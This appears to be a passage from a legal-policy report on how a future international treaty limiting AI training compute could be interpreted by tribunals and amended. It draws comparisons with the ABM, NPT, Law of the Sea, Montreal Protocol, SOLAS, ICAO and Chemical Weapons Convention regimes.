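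Three passages were in dispute. Article II defined a missile defence system as one that counters missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article III allowed a limited number of fixed, land-based systems. In an agreed statement attached to the treaty, the parties added that limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles" would be "subject to discussion" and agreement.

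Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, took the definition to cover only the kinds of components that existed in 1972. On his reading, Article V did not apply to lasers. Only the agreed statement did, and it restricted only their deployment, so the United States could develop and test them in space.

Defenders of the traditional reading replied that "currently" introduced examples rather than a complete list. On their reading, Article V covered every kind of space weapon, while the agreed statement dealt with new technology at the fixed sites that Article III allowed. They could also point to later practice, because American officials had described the treaty to Congress this way for years. The Soviet government also rejected Sofaer's reading.

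Sofaer based much of his case on the secret negotiating record, which he thought showed that the Soviet side had never clearly accepted a ban on testing new technologies. Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, studied the same record and concluded the opposite in 1987. The American negotiators also disagreed with one another. Gerard Smith, who had led the team, defended the traditional reading, while Paul Nitze came to support Sofaer.

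No court could decide the matter, and the joint commission could act only with both governments' consent, so domestic politics settled it for the time being. A few days after the new reading became public, Secretary of State George Shultz said the administration considered it justified but would keep its programme within the traditional limits. In 1987 Congress withheld money for tests that would have exceeded those limits, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading.

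The more restrictive reading also let the treaty keep up with technology. If a limit covers only what existed at signature, the first state to invent something different escapes it, and in the 1980s the United States thought it could be that state. Judges with the power to rule might have closed this loophole without a new agreement. Because AI changes so quickly, literal readings of old definitions would often benefit the most inventive states.

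### What counts as a training run

Suppose an AI treaty copied the definitions in the draft by Scher and colleagues but sent disputes to a tribunal. Article II of the draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". The parameters are the model's weights.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. The definition lists this method by name, so nobody could deny that it is training, but governments could still argue about how much of the computation counts. The draft limits post-training, which comes after a model's basic training, to 10^23 FLOP. Suppose a developer uses 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP to generate attempts and 0.5 × 10^23 to adjust the parameters. Its government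 might claim that only the adjustments count, which would put the developer under the limit. A tribunal would probably count both, since the definition covers the whole process and the adjustments depend on the attempts.

The government might then argue that this was part of pre-training, the model's basic training, for which the limit is 10^24. The draft counts reinforcement learning as pre-training if it comes before any "task- or domain-specific adaptation". Practice on mathematics problems may or may not count as such an adaptation if the aim is better reasoning in general. A tribunal would have to decide, and its decision would change the developer's limit by a factor of ten.

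In the draft's commentary, Scher and colleagues write that they intend the lower limit for models that predate the agreement, but their definition mentions such models only as an example. In a real treaty, a commentary by the drafters would probably count as drafting history. A tribunal that found the definition clear would apply the lower limit to new models too, despite the commentary.

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The definition doesn't mention distillation, but the student's training clearly counts because it changes the student's parameters. It is less clear whether the compute used to generate the teacher's answers counts. If training the student takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP and generating the answers takes 7 × 10^23, the total of 1.3 × 10^24 exceeds the limit for new models, while the student's training alone does not. A tribunal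 could count the compute used for the answers by analogy with reinforcement learning, or exclude it because the answers may be months old, serve many students, or come from another company. It could hardly include the compute used to train the teacher, since that was a separate run on a different model's parameters.

Counting the teacher's answers would serve the draft's purpose of holding capabilities down, but it would hurt some developers more than others. Distillation is a cheap way for a company with few chips to catch up with a stronger competitor, so the stricter reading would probably do more to protect the leaders. A tribunal could therefore entrench their advantage even if its choice between the two meanings was reasonable.

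A tribunal could not call heavy computation at the time of use a training run, even if one task took more than 10^24 FLOP. A model may reason at length before it answers, or make thousands of attempts and choose the best, but its parameters stay the same throughout. The context supports this reading, because the draft's definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes those that leave the parameters unchanged, such as prompting. Scher and colleagues also explain that their framework focuses on training, and that controls on use would be more invasive.

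A complaining state could instead rely on the treaty's purpose. Article I obliges parties not to permit activities that "materially advance" towards artificial superintelligence. But the same sentence limits this to activities "as described in this Agreement", which refers to the articles on training, chips and research. Unless one of those articles covered the activity, the tribunal would have to reject the complaint.

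Systems that adjust some of their parameters while they work on a task fall between training and use. A tribunal could count this as training because it optimises parameters. But each adjustment might be far below the monitoring threshold, and then the limits would affect these systems only if the judges treated thousands of small adjustments as one process.

Some parts of the definition would also adapt to new technology better than others. "Other search/learning methods" is general enough to cover new inventions, and an agreement that might last for decades would meet the International Court's second condition for an evolving meaning. But the draft explains "parameters" by reference to a neural network, and a system built on some other principle may not have one. Its owner could make an argument similar to Sofaer's about lasers. Scher and colleagues chose a broad definition of AI partly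 because a narrow one might push researchers towards methods outside it. They accept that a new approach to AI would probably require an update to the agreement.

### Why no reading turns 10^24 into 10^23

A tribunal can decide which computations count towards a limit and which limit applies, but it cannot change the limit itself. The number 10^24 means the same in every year, unlike a generic term, whose meaning can change over time. If better algorithms let a run of 10^23 FLOP achieve what used to take 10^24, a worried state might ask the judges to read the limit as "10^24 FLOP, or whatever has since become equivalent", but nothing in the definition supports the extra words.

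The draft's context also counts against such a reading. The technical body may revise the thresholds unless a Council member vetoes the change, and judges could not assume that the negotiators had implicitly given them the same power without the veto. Calling the old ceiling absurd would not help either. Article 32 would then allow judges to consult the drafting history to determine what the term means, but that history would presumably confirm that the negotiators meant 10^24.

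Governments might instead start behaving as though the ceiling were 10^23. The International Law Commission presumes that parties who do this intend to interpret their treaty, not amend it, and notes that states have not generally recognised amendment by practice. The International Court of Justice went a little further in the San Juan case, accepting that practice can lead to "a departure from the original intent" through tacit agreement. Even then, a party that wanted to keep the higher ceiling could block the change by objecting.

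This stability is one reason drafters like numbers. Scher and colleagues note that numerical caps prevent arguments about vague language, and cite a 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Governments argued instead about measurement, as when the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations in the 1980s. Many seismologists thought American officials were overestimating the size of the explosions because they had misjudged how shock waves travel through the rock beneath the Soviet test site.

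### Did the parties consent?

Nicaragua's objection in the San Juan case applies to evolutionary interpretation in general. A state agrees to words with the meaning they have at the time. If judges later give them another meaning, the state acquires a duty that its government never accepted and its parliament never approved. The United States made a version of this objection when it complained that WTO judges had created new obligations.

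The International Court replied that the parties to a treaty can agree to a meaning that evolves. Negotiators who write "commerce" into a permanent treaty, instead of listing goods, accept that the word will cover whatever commerce becomes. A judge who limited the word to its 1858 meaning would therefore depart from their intention.

This is a weak account of what the two governments thought in 1858, because the judges had no record of anyone discussing future meanings. They presumed the intention from the word and the treaty's duration. One of them, Leonid Skotnikov, agreed that the right covered tourists but objected to this reasoning. He relied on practice, since Costa Rican boats had carried tourists for at least a decade without protest from Nicaragua. His approach stays closer to the states' consent, but it works only if the other state has not protested.

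Another way to protect consent is to read every limit on a state as narrowly as possible. *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Guillaume* (Guillaume, 2009) supported a restrictive reading of the limits on Nicaragua's sovereignty. Nicaragua had appointed Guillaume to sit in the case. The majority refused to start from a preference for narrow readings. In an AI treaty, narrow reading would resolve each unclear definition in favour of the state that wanted to train more.

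The court's reply is much stronger for a treaty that states have yet to write, because their lawyers now know how judges treat general terms in long-lasting treaties. A government that wants a word to keep its meaning at signature can insist on a closed list or a clause that fixes the definition to a date. If it accepts a general term instead, it can't plausibly complain later that the term covers something new. It can still complain if judges stretch the term beyond any ordinary meaning, and then it matters whether the parties have a practical way to correct the judges' interpretation.

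Evolutionary interpretation therefore gives cautious governments a reason to prefer exact numbers and narrow definitions. The more of these a treaty contains, the less its judges can update it through interpretation, and the more it depends on formal change.

### AI agents as interpreters

AI agents may eventually do some of this interpretation. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes agents that carry out a government's instructions except where this would breach a designated treaty. Such an agent would have to interpret the treaty before acting, usually without a court ruling to guide it. The article discusses two complementary approaches, in which agents could apply the ordinary Vienna rules, or states could write special rules of interpretation into the treaty and create arbitral or judicial bodies for it.

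The proposal itself uses evolutionary interpretation. It relies on an "evolutive reading" of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility to hold governments responsible for what their AI agents do, although the articles were written long before such agents existed.

The Vienna rules would be hard for an agent to follow. It would need evidence of how the parties had applied the treaty, much of which is in diplomatic correspondence that governments keep private. It would also need to detect when an accepted meaning had changed. If two governments trained their agents on different accounts of the same practice, each agent might conclude in good faith that its own side was complying. A shared body that settled disputed meanings for all the agents would reduce this problem, and its rulings would take effect as soon as the agents received them.

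## Formal amendment, protocols and replacement treaties

A state that wants to lower a treaty's training ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP cannot get that change from judges, so it has to persuade other governments to agree on new text. The new text can be an amendment to the treaty, a protocol added to it, or a new treaty that replaces it. The choice determines whose consent the state needs and what happens to a party that refuses.

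### From proposal to entry into force

An amendment normally goes through the same stages as the original treaty. A party sends its proposal to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's official records, and the depositary circulates it. If enough parties are interested, they meet, negotiate and adopt a final text. Adoption settles the wording but does not yet bind anyone. Each government then seeks any domestic approval it needs and formally notifies the depositary that it accepts. The amendment enters into force after a set number of acceptances.

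Formal amendment can take more than a decade even when hardly anyone objects. The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material dealt mainly with material in international transport. In 2004 Austria and 24 other governments proposed also requiring states to protect nuclear facilities, such as power stations, against sabotage. A conference adopted the amendment by consensus in July 2005, but two thirds of the parties had to ratify it, and it entered into force only in May 2016. The US Senate approved it in 2008, but Congress did not pass the laws needed to carry it out until 2015.

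Such a delay would make an amendment on training compute pointless. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, cutting the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP makes up for only about two years of progress.

### Two versions of one treaty

Under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. Article 40 gives every party the right to be notified of a proposed amendment and to join the negotiations. Under its default rule, a party that rejects an amendment keeps its original obligations.

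Suppose the United States, China and France are parties to a treaty with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and only the United States and China accept an amendment lowering it to 10^23. The lower ceiling applies between those two. The old ceiling still applies between France and each of them, because it is the only one both sides have accepted. France may therefore carry out a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and neither of the others has a legal complaint. If Japan joins later without saying otherwise, it is bound by the lower ceiling in relation to the United States and China, and by the old one in relation to France.

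Article 41 lets some of the parties change a treaty among themselves without proposing an amendment to all of them. Unless the treaty expressly allows such side agreements, they must not contradict its terms, harm the other parties' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose. The United States and China could therefore agree on a lower ceiling for themselves, but they could hardly raise their ceiling to 10^25, because France accepted its own limit on the understanding that they would respect theirs.

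### What unanimity costs

Negotiators can avoid two versions of a treaty by providing that no amendment takes effect until every party accepts it. If a treaty has 100 parties and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of accepting an amendment, the chance that all accept is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. For an even chance, each party would have to be 99.3 per cent likely to accept.

With a two-thirds majority rule, the same proposal would almost certainly pass. It would fail only if at least 34 parties refused, and on these figures the expected number of refusals is two. The chance of 34 or more is far below one in a billion.

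In practice, many governments follow an ally or a regional group rather than deciding independently. If the 100 parties acted as ten blocs of ten, each with a 0.98 chance of accepting, all would accept 82 per cent of the time. But blocs can also make a majority less certain. If 40 countries follow one power that is as likely to refuse as to accept, a two-thirds majority fails at least half the time. Negotiators also usually sound out likely opponents before they finish a text, so the proposals that reach a decision are more likely to be accepted than a random proposal.

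The calculation also leaves out bargaining. Under unanimity, a government that likes a proposal may still threaten to block it unless the others offer something in return. The threat is much weaker under a two-thirds rule, because the others can go ahead without that government.

For a training ceiling, the probabilities would differ greatly between states. Most parties have no developer near 10^24 FLOP and would lose little if the ceiling is lowered. The few that have one might refuse outright, and the support of all the others would not help.

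### Vetoes in the NPT and the UN Charter

Article VIII of the NPT gives some parties a veto over amendments. Any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can demand a conference to consider it. A majority of all the parties must then approve it, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every other party that sits on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on the day the depositaries circulate the proposal. The states with a veto must also all ratify the amendment before it enters into force, and even then it binds only the parties that ratify it.

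The board has 35 members, including the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. India usually has a seat but is outside the NPT, so an amendment needs the approval of about 34 governments. If each independently had a 98% chance of approving, the chance that all 34 would approve is about 50%, and they would all then have to ratify the amendment.

The NPT has never been amended, as Scher and colleagues note. The nuclear-weapon states have privileges to protect, and many other parties have also been wary of amendment because a conference called to discuss one article could reopen the whole bargain between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states.

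Governments have also strengthened the system without amending the treaty. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had run a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in any state that signs one with the agency. More than 140 states now have one in force. Signing is voluntary, however, and some states with substantial nuclear industries, such as Brazil, have long declined.

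The power to demand an amendment conference achieves little when some parties can veto the amendment. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Amending it requires a majority that includes the United States, Britain and Russia, so each of the three has a veto. A third of the parties demanded a conference to extend the ban to underground tests. The United States and Britain opposed the change, and the conference, held in January 1991, ended without a vote. Governments instead negotiated a separate treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996. Any of 44 named states can keep that treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it, and thirty years later it was still not in force.

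States with vetoes sometimes give way. Amending the United Nations Charter requires ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and the amendment then binds everyone. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 11 seats to 15, mainly to make room for newly independent countries in Africa and Asia. France and the Soviet Union voted against the change, and the United States and Britain abstained. All four had ratified it by the end of August 1965. None wanted to be seen keeping Africa and Asia out, and the extra seats did not affect the permanent members' veto. They would have been much less likely to ratify an amendment that took away a privilege.

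### A way round the clause: seabed mining in 1994

Governments have also rewritten a treaty, the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, without using its amendment clause. The Convention placed deep seabed minerals under a new International Seabed Authority. It would have required mining companies to share technology with the Authority's own mining enterprise and accept limits on production. After some years, three quarters of the parties could have changed the mining rules for everyone. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign, largely because of these provisions.

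By November 1993, 60 states had ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, enough for it to take effect a year later. Nearly all of them were developing countries, so the International Seabed Authority would have started work with hardly any rich members to pay for it. Under the amendment clause, the Authority's council and assembly, which did not exist yet, had to approve any proposed amendment on mining, and three quarters of the parties then had to ratify it.

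Diplomats wrote a second treaty instead, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Though officially about the "implementation" of the mining rules, it cancelled the production limits, the compulsory technology transfer and the procedure by which three quarters of the parties could have changed the rules. It also reserved a seat on the Authority's council for the state that had the largest economy when the convention took effect, which was the United States.

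The new agreement prevails where it conflicts with the convention, and any state that has joined the convention since July 1994 has automatically accepted both. States that had ratified the convention earlier could sign the agreement and would then be bound unless they objected within a year of its adoption. Governments began applying the agreement provisionally on the day the convention took effect, so there was no period under the old rules.

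The 60 early parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea could have insisted on the original text, but they had little reason to. Commercial mining had turned out to be much further off than people expected in the 1970s, and the International Seabed Authority needed rich members. By refusing to join, the industrial countries had gained more influence over the rules than membership would have given them. Britain and Germany then joined, but the United States, for which the drafters had reserved a seat on the Authority's Council, never has.

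A leading AI state could use the same leverage by staying outside a treaty that cannot work without it. It might demand a higher ceiling or a permanent place on the council in return for joining. Countries with no frontier developers would then have to choose between worse terms and an ineffective treaty, even if the original text gave them strong legal rights.

### Replacing the whole treaty

In 1994 governments also replaced the GATT, whose most important rules could change only if every member accepted. They wrote a new set of agreements under the WTO, including a revised GATT that was legally separate from the old one. The United States and the European Community's members then left the old agreement. Countries that stayed behind would have lost their legal claim to those members' tariff cuts. To keep it, they had to accept the whole package, including patent and copyright rules that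 many poorer countries had resisted.

Replacing a treaty gets around a small state's veto, but it works best for states whose participation the others need. Governments that control the supply of AI chips might leave an outdated AI treaty and sell only to members of its successor. A country that depended on those chips could stay in the old treaty and keep its veto, but get nothing from it. Fixed rules therefore protect weaker parties only as long as the stronger ones have a reason to stay or cannot easily leave.

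### The amendment clauses of the two AI drafts

In the book draft, *Article XIV* lets any party propose an amendment, but a third of the parties must support considering it. Changes to the treaty's main body, the purpose of an article or the voting rules must then be accepted by all, "with no negative votes". A separate, easier procedure lets a majority of the Executive Council approve changes to definitions and methods, including the training thresholds.

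Another paragraph of the same article is hard to reconcile with this. A proposal that the Council recommends to all parties counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days. The paragraph might create an exception, for amendments the Council recommends, to the rule that all parties must accept an amendment, or it might cover only minor changes. The wording closely follows Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the 90-day procedure applies only to administrative and technical matters. But the book draft already has a procedure for technical changes, so the 90-day paragraph would be largely redundant if it covered only minor changes. A tribunal could defend either reading, and the drafters should have chosen one.

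The two readings would have very different effects. Suppose each of 100 parties has a 0.2 per cent chance of objecting to an amendment and a 1.8 per cent chance of failing to respond in time. If every party must expressly accept, the amendment passes about 13 per cent of the time, as before. If silence counts as consent, it passes about 82 per cent of the time. A party can block the amendment by objecting in either case, but delays caused by a slow parliament or a change of government can block it only if express acceptance is required. Some countries might also find it unconstitutional to take on a major new duty by staying silent for 90 days.

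Under Article XIV of the report draft, only the Executive Council can adopt amendments. The Council circulates a proposed amendment to all parties and explains the reasons for it and its expected effects. The amendment takes effect once the Council's members, at first the United States and China, agree on it by consensus. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the Council need not adopt them. These parties do not vote on or ratify the Council's proposals, and they have no period in which to object.

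| Rules | Who can start the process | Who must accept | Does the amendment bind parties that did not accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention (default) | Any party | Each party for itself | No |
| NPT | Any party, and a third can demand a conference | A majority, including all nuclear-weapon states and IAEA board members in the treaty | No |
| UN Charter | Any member | Two thirds, including the five permanent members of the Security Council | Yes |
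| Book draft | Any party, if a third support considering the proposal | All parties, or possibly no objection within 90 days | Only if silence counts as consent |
| Report draft | The Executive Council | The Council's members, by consensus | Yes |

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for this arrangement. A small group of governments can respond quickly to new developments, and the need for consensus protects the limits against short-term pressure to relax them. They also write in their commentary that amendments require "substantial support from the parties", but under the article itself two governments are enough.

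Such a clause would be lawful, because states that joined would have consented to it in advance, but getting them to join might be difficult. Under the UN Charter, the permanent members can block an amendment but cannot make one without two thirds of the membership. Under the report draft, the United States and China could change Canada's obligations without giving Canada a say. US legislators might also object, because the American representative on the Council could accept an amendment without a Senate vote.

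The draft's rules therefore cannot change for either of the two leaders without its acceptance, but they can for everyone else. Having only two members does not guarantee quick decisions either. If each independently had a 98 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, both would accept 96 per cent of the time, but two rivals will often disagree about the amendments that matter. If each had a 50 per cent chance of accepting, only a quarter of proposals would pass.

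### Framework conventions and protocols

Negotiators who expect frequent rule changes can leave the details out of the original treaty. Villalobos and Maas consider this method for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. Under a framework convention, states first accept general duties and later specify them in separate treaties called protocols. The convention usually contains objectives, broad commitments, a regular conference of the parties and a small secretariat. The general duties are binding from the start, though a duty as vague as "take appropriate measures" is hard to break. Most protocols are open only to parties to the convention.

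States can adopt a protocol without amending the original treaty, so a state that dislikes it can stay out without stopping the others. A convention on frontier AI might begin with duties to assess risks and share information. Protocols on incident reporting, model testing and training limits could follow as governments agreed on each.

Villalobos and Maas see several advantages in this. Vague commitments are easier to accept, so a US-led group concerned mainly with model safety and a China-led group that wants a larger share of AI's benefits might join the same system instead of each concluding its own treaty. A standing conference also limits a government's freedom to pick its negotiating partners issue by issue, which gives weaker states a place in later talks.

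They also point to the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments know too little about its effects to regulate it well, and by the time they know more, it may be too established to change. A detailed treaty written in a hurry could lock in poor rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend. A framework convention lets governments set up the institutions early and decide the specific numbers later.

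Adding protocols or new treaties is slow and sometimes takes decades. Villalobos and Maas count eleven years from the UN climate convention's entry into force to that of its Kyoto Protocol, and twenty-two years to that of the Paris Agreement. The two protocols to the biodiversity convention that they list took ten and twenty-one years. The Montreal Protocol entered into force only four months after its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. States had already agreed on the protocol's text in 1987, before the convention was in force.

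Ozone was an easier problem in some ways. Fairly few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were being developed, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Production of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated, so a protocol on training limits could put similar pressure on outsiders. But no substitute would give a government what it hopes to get from more capable AI. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whom Villalobos and Maas cite, argues more generally that states often choose a framework because they are deadlocked over specific duties, and that the deadlock is still there when they start work on the protocol.

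A leading AI state could also join the convention, take its seat at the conference and refuse the protocol on training. The United States is a party to the climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Drafters often guard against such refusals by making a protocol's entry into force depend on ratification by the states that matter most, which gives those states a veto again. Kyoto required ratification by industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which ratified in 2004 after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the WTO. If an AI protocol needed ratification by states with 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, any state with more than 20 per cent could keep it from taking effect.

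Villalobos and Maas think a purely vague convention would be too slow for AI. They propose a hybrid that sets detailed duties where states already agree, for instance on prohibiting certain dangerous systems, and leaves contested questions to protocols. The 1989 Basel Convention similarly set detailed rules on shipping hazardous waste, and a later protocol covered liability. The AI convention would also list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and could make access to some of AI's benefits conditional on compliance.

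The deadlines would be the weakest part of this plan, because a government can fulfil a duty to negotiate without agreeing to anything. The economic incentives are more promising, since they would give a reluctant government something to lose while the talks dragged on.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, is titled a framework convention. Hoxtell (2025) explains in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that its drafters wrote broad, technology-neutral principles so that the treaty could cover new developments without amendment. The organisation's 2001 convention on cybercrime has a similar design and has lasted well. Villalobos and Maas, however, suggest that the AI convention may prove less adaptable over time.

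Broad principles can adapt only within the treaty's scope. A duty to protect privacy can cover AI systems that nobody had thought of in 2024. But the convention leaves out national security, and it lets each government choose how to deal with risks from private companies, a compromise that the United States demanded. Extending the convention to military AI, or adding a ceiling on training, would require an amendment or a protocol.

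Any party, the conference of the parties or the Committee of Ministers may propose an amendment under Article 28. The conference gives an opinion, and the Committee, which represents the Council of Europe's 46 member states, decides whether to approve the text. The amendment enters into force 30 days after every party has accepted it. If Japan joined, it would have no vote in the Committee but could block an amendment by not accepting it.

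Under Article 29, nobody can force an unwilling government to settle a dispute, but judges may still influence what the convention means. Hoxtell expects national courts, and indirectly the European Court of Human Rights, to draw on the convention's principles when they apply existing human rights law to AI. Courts outside the convention's own system would then gradually work out what it requires, while the convention would be about as hard to amend as a treaty can be.

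None of these procedures is in use yet. The convention requires five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. In 2026 the European Parliament consented to ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The European Union ratified on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026), twenty months after the convention opened for signature. Albania signed a month later and became the 21st signatory, according to another Council of Europe announcement (2026).

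The EU was then the only party on the Council of Europe's list. It counts towards the five required ratifications but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states. It signed on behalf of its 27 members, none of which is listed separately, so those three will probably have to come from other European signatories, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration. Early ratifiers will have an advantage over later members because the convention lets the first parties write the conference's rules of procedure.

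## Rule-making by treaty bodies: annexes, adjustments and tacit acceptance

Some treaties avoid the slow formal amendment process by letting a conference, council or technical body change certain rules without another ratification. These rules are usually in annexes, separate parts of a treaty that contain lists, numbers or methods.

A state that consents to such a procedure accepts rules that nobody has written yet. The state's risk depends on which rules the procedure covers, who has to agree to a change, and whether a state can opt out of a change it dislikes. Treaties on ozone, shipping, aviation and chemical weapons differ on all three.

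### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the late 1990s. CFCs are chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Scientists soon concluded that this cut was far too small. By November 1992 the parties had replaced the target with a complete phase-out by the start of 1996, and no parliament had to ratify the new dates.

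The parties made these changes through Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. It covers adjustments, which change how much of an already listed chemical countries may produce or consume, and by when. Parties propose adjustments on the basis of regular expert assessments, and the secretariat circulates each proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, if they include majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries.

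An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol normally takes effect six months after the depositary announces it, and it binds every party, including any that voted against it. A party cannot exempt itself by objecting, so a government that cannot accept the new limit has to leave the treaty. The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, most of which entered into force for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* prints the 1992 adjustments in place of the original text.

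By 2018 the parties had adjusted the Protocol at seven meetings, always by consensus. In 2007 they moved developing countries' deadline for phasing out HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs, from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment. This was easier to accept because a fund financed by richer countries pays much of the cost of converting factories.

Adding a new chemical to the Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. In October 2016, the parties agreed in Kigali to limit HFCs, a later group of substitutes that warm the climate. The amendment entered into force in January 2019 for the states that had ratified it by then, but the US Senate did not approve it until September 2022. The same governments had changed the limits on an already listed chemical in eight months.

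The difference makes sense because a party that has promised to phase out CFCs has already accepted that its CFC industry will shrink, while a new chemical may affect an industry the treaty did not cover. Under an AI treaty of this kind, the parties could quickly lower the ceiling on training, but they would need an amendment to limit the computing power used to run finished models.

### Silence as consent in shipping

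Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), but none entered into force. Two thirds of the parties had to accept each one. *Conventions*, by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, notes that this was usually more acceptances than a convention had originally needed to enter into force. Few governments opposed the changes, but many never got round to accepting them.

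The 1974 version of SOLAS treats silence as consent, a procedure called tacit acceptance. Any party may propose a change to the technical annex, and two thirds of the parties voting in the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee can adopt it. The parties then have two years to object, though the committee can shorten this to as little as one year. The change fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Changes now usually take effect within 18 to 24 months. In the spring of 2024, for example, the IMO's committees adopted a rule requiring ships to report containers lost overboard. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026*.

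A government that objects to a change is not bound by it, even if the change takes effect for everyone else, according to the text of Article VIII published by the legal information service i-law. Tacit acceptance doesn't apply to the convention's articles or to the first chapter of the annex, which includes the rules on surveys and certificates. Changes to those parts bind only the governments that expressly accept them.

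A state that objects to a new shipping rule gains little, because its ships still call at ports where other governments apply the rule. A state that refused a lower ceiling on AI training would gain much more, because its developers could keep training larger models while their competitors stopped. An AI treaty could use the deadline for objections and the rule that silence counts as acceptance, but it would have to leave out the exemption for individual states that object.

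### Aviation standards and notified differences

Aviation rules give states more freedom. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards on matters such as pilot licences, aircraft noise and airport security. Governments and expert panels propose standards, and ICAO consults all 193 member states on the drafts. Two thirds of its 36-member Council must then vote for a standard, which takes effect unless a majority of all member states disapproves within about three months. The process usually takes around two years.

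A state that finds a standard impracticable may follow its own rule if it notifies ICAO of the difference, within 60 days if the standard is a change to an existing one. In 2003 the Council required pilots and air traffic controllers to prove by March 2008 that they spoke the language they use on the radio well enough, which is usually English on international routes. Many countries were not ready, and ICAO gave them three more years if they published plans for catching up.

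States have a reason not to depart from a standard, because other countries need not recognise licences or certificates that fall below it. They cannot depart from ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas, where no state controls the airspace.

Methods for testing AI models could work similarly. A government that preferred a different test could notify the others, which could then decide whether to trust its results. A limit on training is more like the rules over the high seas, because exempting one state would endanger the others.

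### How Novichok agents joined the chemical weapons list

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. But Schedule 1, its list of the chemicals that require the strictest declarations and inspections, did not include Novichok agents, and no schedule had changed since the treaty took effect in 1997.

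Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, follows the case through the treaty's simplified procedure for technical changes:

1. On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions to Schedule 1.
2. The head of the treaty's secretariat evaluated the proposal by mid-December.
3. On 14 January 2019 the Executive Council approved it by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it.
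4. All parties then had 90 days to object. If none had done so, the change would have passed without a further vote, but Russia objected on 9 April.
5. Russia had also made a proposal of its own, in five parts. The Council rejected it in February, largely because the secretariat found that one part did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Burundi objected to the rejection.
6. The objections sent both proposals to the conference of all parties, which could have decided by a two-thirds majority. Russia revised its proposal, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both by consensus, with one stroke of the gavel.

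The additions took effect for all parties on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the official notification, according to Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment*, though Kelle gives the date as 20 June. The procedure took about 20 months, during a bitter dispute in which Russia was both the accused state and one of the parties making the decision.

A single objection delayed the change but could not stop it, because the objection only moved the decision to a larger body. Governments could bargain there, and Russia got some of its own chemicals onto the list. An AI treaty could treat objections to a new threshold the same way, though it would need a much faster timetable.

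Kelle also warns that lists have limits. In August 2020, two months after the additions took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Laboratories found a nerve agent that was on none of the schedules, although its structure combined features of several chemicals that the parties had just added. The CWC's general prohibition still covered it. A list of forbidden training methods would have similar gaps, so an AI treaty would also need a general rule to cover unlisted methods.

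### Thirty days to confirm a new threshold

In the report draft by Scher and colleagues, the Coalition Technical Body proposes changes to definitions and thresholds. An ordinary change stands unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes it. If a delay would create a security risk, the body's Director-General may immediately change the training thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that owners must declare, or the limits on research. These emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them.

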